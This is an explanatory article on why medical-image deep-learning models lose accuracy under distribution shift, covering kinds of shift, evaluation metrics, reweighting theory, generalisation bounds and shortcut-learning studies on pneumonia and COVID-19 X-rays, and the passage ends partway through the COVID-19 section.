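# Why deep-learning models for medical images lose accuracy when scanners, patients and diseases change, and why they need updating

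## Image-reading models and the kinds of change they meet

Deep-learning models for medical images are computer programs that take in a scan, an X-ray or a photograph of a tissue slide and produce a score, a label or an outline. For example, a model might score how likely a mammogram is to show cancer, or outline a tumour so that a radiotherapy team can plan its treatment. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 medical devices with AI by March 2025, for imaging and other uses. A model's accuracy often falls when differences in scanners, patients or diseases make a hospital's images or diagnoses differ from those in the model's training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

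### From labelled images to a locked model

A deep network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is trained on labelled images, where the label may be a biopsy result, a radiologist's reading or a hand-drawn outline. The network makes a prediction from each image, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Because the network isn't given a description of a tumour, it learns whatever patterns in the pixels lower the error. These can include shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but aren't signs of disease.

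Developers divide their labelled images into three sets (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019, *Causality matters in medical imaging*). They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the validation set to monitor progress and stop training before the model merely memorises its examples, and the test set, kept aside until the end, to measure the published accuracy. If one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test partly measures what the model has memorised. The 2026 review *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* calls splitting by patient a minimum safeguard and found many articles that did not clearly state how they had split their data. Teams also tend to reuse a test set over many rounds of development, and Castro and colleagues warn that information from it then leaks into training. Even a clean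 test set usually comes from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training set, so it estimates the model's accuracy on images similar to those it was trained on.

For a yes-or-no task, the network typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone chooses a decision threshold, the score above which the software flags a case. The maker then releases the model locked, meaning that its parameters stay fixed until the next version. Commercial mammography models do get new versions, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes, and results for one version do not automatically hold for the next. According to the 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a programme that buys such a system buys "a specific version, calibrated for specific hardware". Locking helps with testing because the model being tested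 does not change, but it also means that the model does not adapt as the hospital around it changes.

### Measuring how well a model does

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags. If it flags 90 of 100 cancers, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. If it leaves 900 of 1,000 healthy women unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity.

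The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity over all thresholds. An AUC of 0.9 means that a randomly chosen diseased case has a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so if scores between 0 and 1 were all halved, it would stay the same, although none would exceed a threshold of 0.5. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) lists this independence from threshold and scale as an advantage for some purposes and a defect for others.

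Calibration is how closely a model's scores match real frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 of them have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two British calculators of heart-disease risk, which use patient records instead of images. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual cut-off of 20% risk, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the second would select 206, because it overstated everyone's risk.

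For outlines, the usual measure is the Dice coefficient, which *Radiological images and machine learning* (2019) defines as the overlap of two regions divided by their average size:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the model and an expert each mark 100 pixels and agree on 80, the Dice score is 0.8. Large structures dominate the score, so the average can be high even when the model misses small lesions entirely.

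A model can rank cases about equally well on two sets of images but flag them differently, as has happened in mammography. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* compared one AI system, at one threshold, on examinations from two makers' machines. The AUCs were 0.93 and 0.92, with no detectable difference. Sensitivity was 90.1% on the first maker's machines and 81.8% on the second's, while specificity rose from 86.4% to 89.7%. Scores were lower on the second maker's images, so fewer cases reached the threshold. Some of that may come from the women rather than the machines, since the two sets of examinations were separate. A study of three devices, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found that giving each device its own threshold cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

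Sensitivity and specificity also leave out something a doctor wants to know, namely how often a flag is right. That depends on how common the disease is:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sens} \times \text{prev}}{\text{sens} \times \text{prev} + (1-\text{spec}) \times (1-\text{prev})}$$

Here PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, and prev is the disease's prevalence. If a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, half of its flags are correct in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, but only about one in twelve is correct in a screening programme where one person in a hundred has it.

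### What happens to an image before the model receives it

*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that produce a mammogram file. First a radiographer compresses the breast under a paddle, usually to a thickness of 20 to 100 millimetres. A thicker breast needs a longer exposure and a more energetic beam, which leaves less contrast between tissues. The metal target and filter in the X-ray tube and the voltage across the tube shape the beam. A grid in front of the detector, if there is one, removes scattered rays, and the detector adds blur and noise. Software then corrects for dead detector elements and uneven response, producing what engineers call the "for processing" image.

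A raw mammogram holds more shades than the eye can distinguish, so the manufacturer's proprietary software compresses the range, sharpens edges and suppresses noise to make the "for presentation" version that radiologists read instead. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies also design their mammography products for this version, mostly because hospitals rarely keep the raw image for long. The AI software therefore works from images already adjusted for human eyes, sometimes to suit a particular clinic's preferences.

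CT and MRI add a step, reconstruction, in which a computer calculates the image from raw measurements. In CT, the operator chooses a reconstruction kernel, a filter that can produce a smoother or sharper image from the same raw data.

The last source of variation is the file. Most scanners write DICOM, the standard format for medical images, with a header that records the machine, settings and software version. Hospitals and manufacturers fill in the header inconsistently, and some details are in private fields whose layout varies by manufacturer. Exporting the file can also alter the pixels. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) exported a single eye scan by three routes and ran the same outlining model on each copy. The result was correct on one copy, the outlined retina had gaps on another,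 and on the third the model failed to trace a membrane that had become too faint.

These settings vary in practice. Mackenzie and colleagues collected image headers from test-object images taken on 498 British mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. The systems included seven models of machine, and each model ran between two and seven versions of the workstation software. Siemens machines operated at 80% to 150% of the standard dose, with only 32% of them at the standard. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines all had different processing settings. One medical physics department also had records going back to 2011 for 26 Hologic systems, and over those years between two and six software versions were in use at the same time.

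The audit counted settings and did not run any AI on the images, so it shows only how many chances there are for a mismatch. But none of these changes has to go through the company that made the AI. A service engineer can reset a dose level, a clinic can ask for sharper images, and a scanner maker can release an upgrade. One such upgrade, in Aberdeen, multiplied an AI system's recalls although people could hardly see any difference in the images.

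### Distribution shift and its five kinds

Let $X$ stand for an image and $Y$ for its label. The training data follow some joint distribution $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$, which fixes how often each combination of image and label turns up, and the cases in use follow another, $P_{\text{use}}(X,Y)$. Distribution shift means that

$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(X,Y).$$

Standard learning methods assume that the data a model is trained on and the data it later meets have the same distribution. In *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022) call this assumption oversimplified for medical images, because tissue, doctors' labelling and the physics of imaging all vary.

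The inequality does not show what changed. The most widely used way to break it down is the causal account that Castro, Walker and Glocker published in a journal in 2020. They add a third quantity, $Z$, the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly and which the image measures imperfectly. They then ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. A melanoma exists before anyone photographs it, so the disease causes the image. When an expert outlines a tumour by hand, the image causes the label, because the expert draws the outline from the image. By their test, the image causes the label if editing the pixels before labelling could have changed the label.

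The two directions give two ways of breaking up the joint distribution:

$$\text{disease causes image:}\quad P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Z)$$
$$\text{image causes label:}\quad P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

One factor, $P(X \mid Z)$, appears in both. That leaves five different factors, and each can change on its own.

Acquisition shift is a change in $P(X \mid Z)$, meaning that the same body produces a different image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the example of a prostate model trained on images from a 3-tesla research MRI scanner and then used on images from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines.

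Population shift is a change in $P(Z)$, that is, in who is scanned. If the research volunteers were mostly young and the clinic's patients are older, the two groups' prostates will differ in size and appearance. In theory this is the mildest kind of change, because the correct reading of any given image stays the same, and a flexible enough model should stay accurate as long as its training data included such patients. Its accuracy is not guaranteed for patients outside that range. Ong and colleagues took a model that outlined the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, very accurately in healthy eyes and applied it to eyes with macular degeneration. In one of these eyes, the model mistook a blister-like detachment under the retina for the choroid.

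Prevalence shift is a change in $P(Y)$. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained when a disease was rare and used during an outbreak. Sick patients look the same as before, but there are more of them, so scores that were well calibrated now understate the risk.

In manifestation shift, the disease itself looks different in the body, so $P(Z \mid Y)$ changes. A new drug that shrinks tumours or leaves scars around them would cause this. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists the effects of treatment among the reasons older training data become outdated.

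Annotation shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, where experts label the same image differently. Two hospitals may use different grading scales, or one may employ senior radiologists and the other trainees. Measured accuracy can then drop even if the model's output on every image stays the same, because the labels used to score it have changed.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, group acquisition and population shift together as "covariate shift" and distinguish it from prevalence shift. They separate the two because adjusting a model's scores can often correct a pure prevalence shift, but the same adjustment may badly damage calibration when the real cause is a new scanner. The two are easy to confuse, since either can push the scores up or down in much the same way. Castro and colleagues see no way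 to correct manifestation or annotation shift without strong assumptions about what changed, unless experts relabel cases.

Moving a model between hospitals usually involves more than one kind of change at a time. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested a Duke University model on images from Emory University and from the software company iCAD. The model classifies the edge of a breast mass and uses that to predict whether the mass is malignant. The researchers went through the five kinds of change one by one and could give figures or facts for four.

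| Kind of shift | Duke test set | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 63 GE, 15 Hologic | 103 Hologic | 234 GE, 124 Hologic, 91 Siemens |
| Population (aged 50 or under) | 17% | 30% | 10% |
| Prevalence (malignant) | 36 of 78 | 27 of 103 | 447 of 449 |
| Annotation | one radiologist | several, during routine screening | several, noting only whether the edge was spiky |

They could only presume the fifth, manifestation shift, from the small training set of 516 lesions. The AUC for classifying edges fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 at iCAD. For malignancy it fell from 0.84 to 0.74 at Emory, though the confidence intervals overlap. The difference probably has something to do with annotation, because biopsies determined malignancy at every site, whereas edge type depended on each radiologist's judgement. Beyond that, nobody can divide the loss among the causes, because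 scanner, patients, disease rate and labellers all changed together.

### Another hospital, or the same hospital later

Moffett and colleagues tested whether a model works at another site. Whether it keeps working at a site that already uses it is a separate question, though discussions of "AI degradation" often conflate the two. Guan and colleagues distinguish variation across environments from variation within one, and Ong and colleagues use the terms "setting drift" and "temporal drift". Here, "drift" means only temporal drift, a shift that arises over time at a site where the model is already in use.

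All five kinds of shift can occur both when a model moves to a new hospital and as time passes at the same one. A move brings many changes at once. At a single hospital, most things stay the same from month to month, but a software upgrade can change every image overnight, or the average age of patients can rise too slowly for any one month to look unusual. A model could do poorly at a second hospital but stay accurate for a decade at the first. It could also pass tests at ten hospitals, then fail at one of them after an upgrade that none had installed at the time of testing.

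A large loss of accuracy at another hospital is evidence that a model is sensitive to some change, but it does not show how fast the model's accuracy will decline over time. That rate also depends on how often such changes reach a given site and how many are big enough to matter. Measuring it requires tests on later images from the same site, or records from actual use. The 2026 brain-imaging review treats tests at other sites and tests on later data as complementary and does not simply rank one above the other. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* observes that much work has gone into making models generalise to new populations and relatively little into monitoring models already in use.

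Part of the reason is that drift is hard to measure, because images from routine practice do not come with labels as test sets do. Mackenzie and colleagues note that in breast screening, a mammogram ideally counts as normal only once the woman's next screening has confirmed it. Training sets are therefore at least a few years old before anyone uses them, and a hospital has to wait just as long to learn this year's sensitivity.

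## Theory: why low error on old images promises little on new ones

Training makes a network's error small on average, and the average covers only the training images. Let the loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ be a number that grows as the output of network $f$ on image $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$. Training searches for the network with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

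where the sum runs over the $n$ training cases. For any given network, this average approaches the expected loss under the training distribution as $n$ grows. No other distribution appears in the formula, so a low value puts no limit on the loss under a different one.

Suppose 99% of the training images come from scanner A and 1% from scanner B. One network misreads 2% of A's images and 40% of B's, for an average error of 2.4%. A second network misreads 3% of the images from either scanner, for an average of 3%. Training to minimise average error favours the first network, and so does testing on the same mixture of scanners. A hospital that owns only scanner B then gets a network that misreads 40% of its images, although the second network would misread only 3%.

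### Reweighting the old images

Shimodaira proposed a correction for this in 2000, which Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, extended to the choice between models. Let $p(x)$ be the density of image $x$ among the old images and $q(x)$ its density among the new ones. Let $L(x)$ be the network's expected loss on image $x$, and assume that the correct reading of any given image has stayed the same, so that $L(x)$ is the same in both places. The expected loss on the new images is then

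$$\int L(x)\,q(x)\,dx=\int L(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The right-hand side is an average over the old images, with each case multiplied by $q(x)/p(x)$. A developer can therefore train for the new hospital by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

and this takes no labels from the new hospital, only enough unlabelled images to estimate the ratio. If half of the new hospital's images come from each scanner, A's training images get a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51, and B's get 0.5/0.01, or 50. The first network's weighted error is 21% and the second's is still 3%, so training now picks the second.

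The drawback is that a few images can have most of the influence. Out of 10,000 training images, the 100 from scanner B carry half the total weight, and a few unusual ones among them can change the result. Sugiyama and colleagues warn that the weighted method can be unstable for this reason. One remedy is to make the weights more even by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, but the developer must then choose the power.

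They tested ways of choosing the power in a simulation, fitting a straight line to a curve from 150 training points and then predicting at inputs mostly beyond the training range. Ordinary validation on old data misestimated the error and led to the wrong model, with an average test error of 0.356 over 1,000 repetitions. Weighting the validation cases as well reduced the error to 0.077, close to the 0.069 from the best possible choice.

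In deep networks, importance weights may have little effect even where the mathematics behind them is sound. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights changed standard networks early in training, but the effect faded until the weighted and unweighted networks were indistinguishable for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same in similar experiments on toy data and small everyday photographs. A plausible explanation is that a large network can fit nearly every training case, which leaves hardly any error for the weights to rescale.

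### Why reweighting fails on a new scanner

A more basic problem arises when the new hospital has a scanner C whose images are unlike any in the training set. For those images $p(x)=0$, so the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is undefined. The weighted sum can still be computed because it uses only the old images, but it leaves out the images from C. If half of the new hospital's images come from A and half from C, the first network's weighted error is half of 2%, or 1%. If the network misreads 40% of C's images, its true error is 21%. At a hospital that uses only scanner C, every training image gets a weight of zero, so the weighted error is zero for any network.

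Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved in general that the weighted loss equals the true loss when the old data cover everything in the new data, and is always too low when the new data include cases that could not occur in the old data. They illustrated this with points of two classes spread over four squares, where the training data came only from the left two. Reweighting worked well for one arrangement of the classes and failed completely for another. Their own method adds a few labelled cases from the uncovered region to the training data, so it needs the new labels that reweighting was supposed to avoid.

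In practice $p(x)$ is seldom exactly zero, since noise could produce almost any pattern of pixels. Sugiyama and colleagues limit their method to what they call weak extrapolation, where training cases are few, and set aside regions that have none. Nearly all the images from a scanner with a different sharpening filter can fall in such a region. Two networks that agree on every old image may then disagree on every new one, and no calculation on the old images can show which network is right.

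### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, built a limit on the new error out of this kind of disagreement. Their paper appeared in print in 2010 and covers yes-or-no tasks. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of all networks that training could produce, $h$ any one of them, and $m$ the number of unlabelled images available from each hospital. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

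$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\le\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda.$$

The left side is the network's error rate at the new hospital, and the first term on the right is its error rate at the old one.

The second term measures how different the two sets of images are, as far as networks in $\mathcal{H}$ can detect. If two networks in the class disagree on 2% of the old images and 42% of the new, the gap in their disagreement rates is 0.4. Half the divergence $\hat d$ is the largest such gap over all pairs of networks in the class. Ben-David and colleagues show that developers can approximate a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell old images from new. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the divergence is near zero. If it sorts them perfectly, half the divergence is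 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

The square-root term accounts for having only $m$ images from each hospital. It grows with the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of cases that networks in the class could label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and 100,000 images from each hospital, this term alone is about 62, although no error rate can exceed 1.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total of old and new error that any single network in the class could achieve. Annotation shift is one cause of a large $\lambda$. If experts at the two hospitals would label a fifth of the same images differently, no network could match both sets of labels, and $\lambda$ would be at least 0.2. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new hospital.

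To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the network that achieves $\lambda$. On old images, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates. On new images, their rate of disagreement can exceed that sum by at most half the divergence. Adding the error rate of $h^*$ on new images gives the bound, apart from the allowance for limited data.

### Why the bound does not predict failure

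An upper bound limits how large the error can be. A bound of 60% is correct whether a network misreads 60% of the new images or only 3%, so predicting failure would require a lower bound.

The bound may also be high for a reason unrelated to the network a hospital installs, because the divergence depends on the worst pair of networks in the whole class. Suppose a new scanner leaves a faint texture on every image. A classifier could use the texture to tell old images from new almost perfectly, which would make the bound useless, even though a diagnostic network that ignored the texture would be as accurate as before.

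Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested the theory on about 12,000 trained networks, using rotated digits, photographs and artwork but no medical scans. The theory had limited power to predict which networks would do well on a new kind of image, and many did well even though their internal features clearly separated old images from new. Networks with the same accuracy on familiar images varied widely on unfamiliar ones. Some measures without such a theoretical basis, including how uncertain a network's outputs were, predicted the results better.

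For deep networks, these bounds are usually too large to be useful. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 such bounds and found that none of the original papers had calculated its bound in full. They then calculated four bounds on a deliberately favourable chest X-ray task. The old set was one public collection plus a fifth of another, and the new set was the rest of the second collection. All four bounds exceeded 1, even though every kind of new image also occurred among the old ones.

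Some of the bounds fell below 1 once the researchers used part of the training data to fix a starting point and counted only how far the network's parameters moved from there. The tightest bound that needed no new labels used reweighting, so it depends on overlap between the old and new images, which a new scanner can destroy. It also applies to the average of many slightly different copies of a network, whereas a hospital runs a single copy. Most of the experiments used images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

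Newer methods do better by bounding the error of one given network at a time. In 2023 Rosenfeld and Garg proposed training a second network, the critic, to agree with the first on old images and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The critic's labels are treated as the worst plausible version of the correct ones. The bound on the new error is the old error, plus the increase in disagreement from old images to new ones, plus an allowance for limited data. It doesn't involve VC dimension, and with 10,000 images from each site and 95% confidence, the allowance is under 3 percentage points.

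Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, noticed that the critic's training goals conflict wherever old and new images look alike. They removed the goal of disagreeing there, which made the bounds tighter while keeping them reliable on their benchmarks. Both versions assume that the critic disagrees with the network at least as much as the true labels do, and that old and new images follow the same labelling rule. Nobody can check either assumption without labels from the new site.

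### When every score moves by the same amount

We can calculate the harm done when every score changes by the same amount but the threshold stays fixed. Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and diseased patients' scores follow $N(2,1)$. These are raw scores, before the network converts them to values between 0 and 1. The software flags every score above 1.65. Suppose a scanner upgrade then adds 1 to every score.

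| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 5% | 26% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 91% |

The AUC depends on the difference between a diseased patient's score and a healthy patient's. This difference is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2 before and after the upgrade, so the AUC stays at $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})\approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. But a threshold of 1.65 on the new scores is equivalent to 0.65 on the old ones. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are diseased, the software therefore finds about 27 more diseased patients after the upgrade and raises nearly 190 more false alarms.

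If the upgrade instead subtracted 1 from every score, false alarms would almost vanish and sensitivity would drop to 26%, but the AUC would still be 0.92. The AUC would change only if the two groups' scores shifted by different amounts. For example, adding 1 to the healthy scores alone would lower it to 0.76.

Real upgrades have moved scores past a fixed threshold, as the Aberdeen recalls showed. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* describes its thresholds of 0.245, 0.050 and 0.135 as specific to its datasets, because a change of microscope or stain could shift the scores. In the example, either raising the threshold to 2.65 or aligning the new scores with the old ones would undo the damage completely. However, the alignment method in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* assumes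 that prevalence has stayed roughly constant.

### When the disease becomes rarer or more common

When a disease is rarer, a smaller share of a model's flags are correct, as the formula for positive predictive value implies. For a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, this share falls from 67% at 10% prevalence to 15% at 1%. Overall accuracy, the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, can hide this drop. In this example, it rises slightly, from 94.5% to 95.0%.

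The scores need adjusting too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has the disease are the odds before the scan multiplied by a factor that depends on the image. A pure prevalence shift changes only the odds before the scan. If $s$ is a calibrated score at the old prevalence $\pi$, the correct score $s'$ at the new prevalence $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

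When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the last factor is 1/11, and a patient's score of 50% should become about 8%. A clinic that treats everyone with a risk of 50% or more would treat this patient by mistake if it used the uncorrected score.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau and colleagues simulated new settings for 30 medical image classification tasks by changing how common each class was, up to a tenfold imbalance. Calibration worsened as the class mix moved away from that of the development data, and decision thresholds tuned on that data no longer suited the new mix.

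Accuracy differed between the development data and the simulated setting by up to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. For F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, the gap reached 0.46. The AUC stayed the same. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new prevalence cut the expected loss from errors by 25% on average, but only one of the 53 papers the team reviewed mentioned recalibration.

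A hospital often doesn't know its prevalence, but it may be able to estimate it. The simplest approach uses the share of people the model flags, which equals sensitivity times prevalence plus the false-positive rate times the healthy share. If the model above flags 5.85% of people, prevalence is 1%. Godau and colleagues report in the journal version of their work, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), that such data-driven estimates were accurate and reliable on the same number of tasks, without any new labels.

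However, the adjustment has to be the right one. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 73.9% of the development cases were benign, compared with 52.2% of the test cases. The researchers calibrated their model with temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme by a common factor but does not correct for a change in disease prevalence. A separate correction for prevalence reduced the calibration error.

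### What needs measuring

The estimate of prevalence from flags works only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, and a new scanner can change both. In the score-shift example, where prevalence is 10%, the scanner upgrade raises the share of patients flagged from 11% to 32%. A hospital that put the new figure into the formula would conclude that 47% of its patients had the disease. It could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If prevalence really had risen to 47% but the hospital blamed the scanner and raised its threshold to 2.65, sensitivity would fall from 64% to 26%.

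Looking at the images as well as the scores helps to tell the two apart. With 250 mammography examinations, Roschewitz and colleagues detected only 25% of scanner changes from the model's outputs. Comparing image features extracted by a trained network raised this to at least 80%. But a detected scanner change may not have affected accuracy, and a hospital has to wait for correct labels to find out. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that reweighting assumes the link between image and label hasn't changed, an assumption that usually can't be verified in practice.

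All these formulas take the new distribution as given, so they cannot show which changes a hospital will face or how often. The accuracy a network loses after a change depends on which image features it relies on, and two networks with the same error on old images may rely on different features.

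## Experiments on the cues that networks use

A trained network contains no list of the features it relies on, so researchers find them by experiment. They compare a network's scores on images from different hospitals, edit the images, or retrain the same network with one thing changed. In many of these experiments, networks had learned signs of the hospital or the machine as well as signs of the disease.

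### Why a faint pattern is enough

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image and respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it occurs. A network can also average these responses, which makes very faint patterns detectable. Suppose one machine's software changes a filter's response by $\delta$ at every position, while the response otherwise varies at random between positions with standard deviation $\sigma$. After averaging over $N$ independent positions, the gap between this machine's images and another's, in standard deviations, is

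$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}.$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 positions, so $\sqrt{N}$ is 224. A change of 1% of $\sigma$ becomes a gap of 2.24 standard deviations, enough to tell the two machines apart with an AUC of 0.94. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the true gain is smaller, but a network can still identify a machine from a texture too weak for a radiologist to notice.

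Nothing in the training data marks such a pattern as irrelevant. Consider a model with just two cues. Let $u$ be 1 if the image shows the disease and 0 if not, and let $v$ be 1 if the image carries a marker that one ward's technicians use. The score is

$$s = au + bv,$$

and training adjusts $a$ and $b$ so that diseased patients score 1 and healthy patients score 0. If all the diseased patients in the training data have the marker and none of the healthy ones do, only the sum $a+b$ affects the score. A model with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$ makes exactly the same predictions as one with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, both on the training images and on test images from the same ward. At a hospital without markers, diseased patients score 0.9 on one model and 0.1 on the other. With a threshold of 0.5, one model finds all of them and the other finds none.

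Training starts from random parameter values, which determine the final model. It changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. Because $u$ and $v$ are equal in every image, $a$ and $b$ always change by the same amount, so $a-b$ keeps its initial value. Starting from $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.3$ leads to $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, and swapping the two starting values swaps the final ones.

In real data, the shortcut may even be the better cue. If the disease is hard to see in some patients, the marker improves accuracy, and a network must use it to reach the lowest error on old images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give the example of a skin-cancer network that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. They call this a structural failure because every well-trained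 network will share it. They use "underspecification" for cases like the two-cue model, where the data don't determine which cue a network uses.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, or on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. None of the test patients had images in the training data.

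| Training images | AUC, same source | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. Its much higher AUC on the joint test set came from comparing patients across hospitals. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, Mount Sinai supplied roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the joint test set but only about a fifth of the other X-rays. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

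To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right was a strong clue, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

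This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
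| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on patients from those two hospitals. None of this gain carried over to Indiana, so the shortcut inflated the internal score. It is less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide. In the original experiment, the pooled network had the highest Indiana score of the three, so the shortcut may have done little damage there.

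### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. The groups had typically taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected people from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal publication 2021) rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned.

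The first dataset combined 408 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 from NIH. The second combined 1,596 X-rays of infected patients with 96,270 from before the pandemic, all from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new patients from the same dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish one. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did worse on the other dataset, even though all their training images came from one region. Their AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60% in the second.

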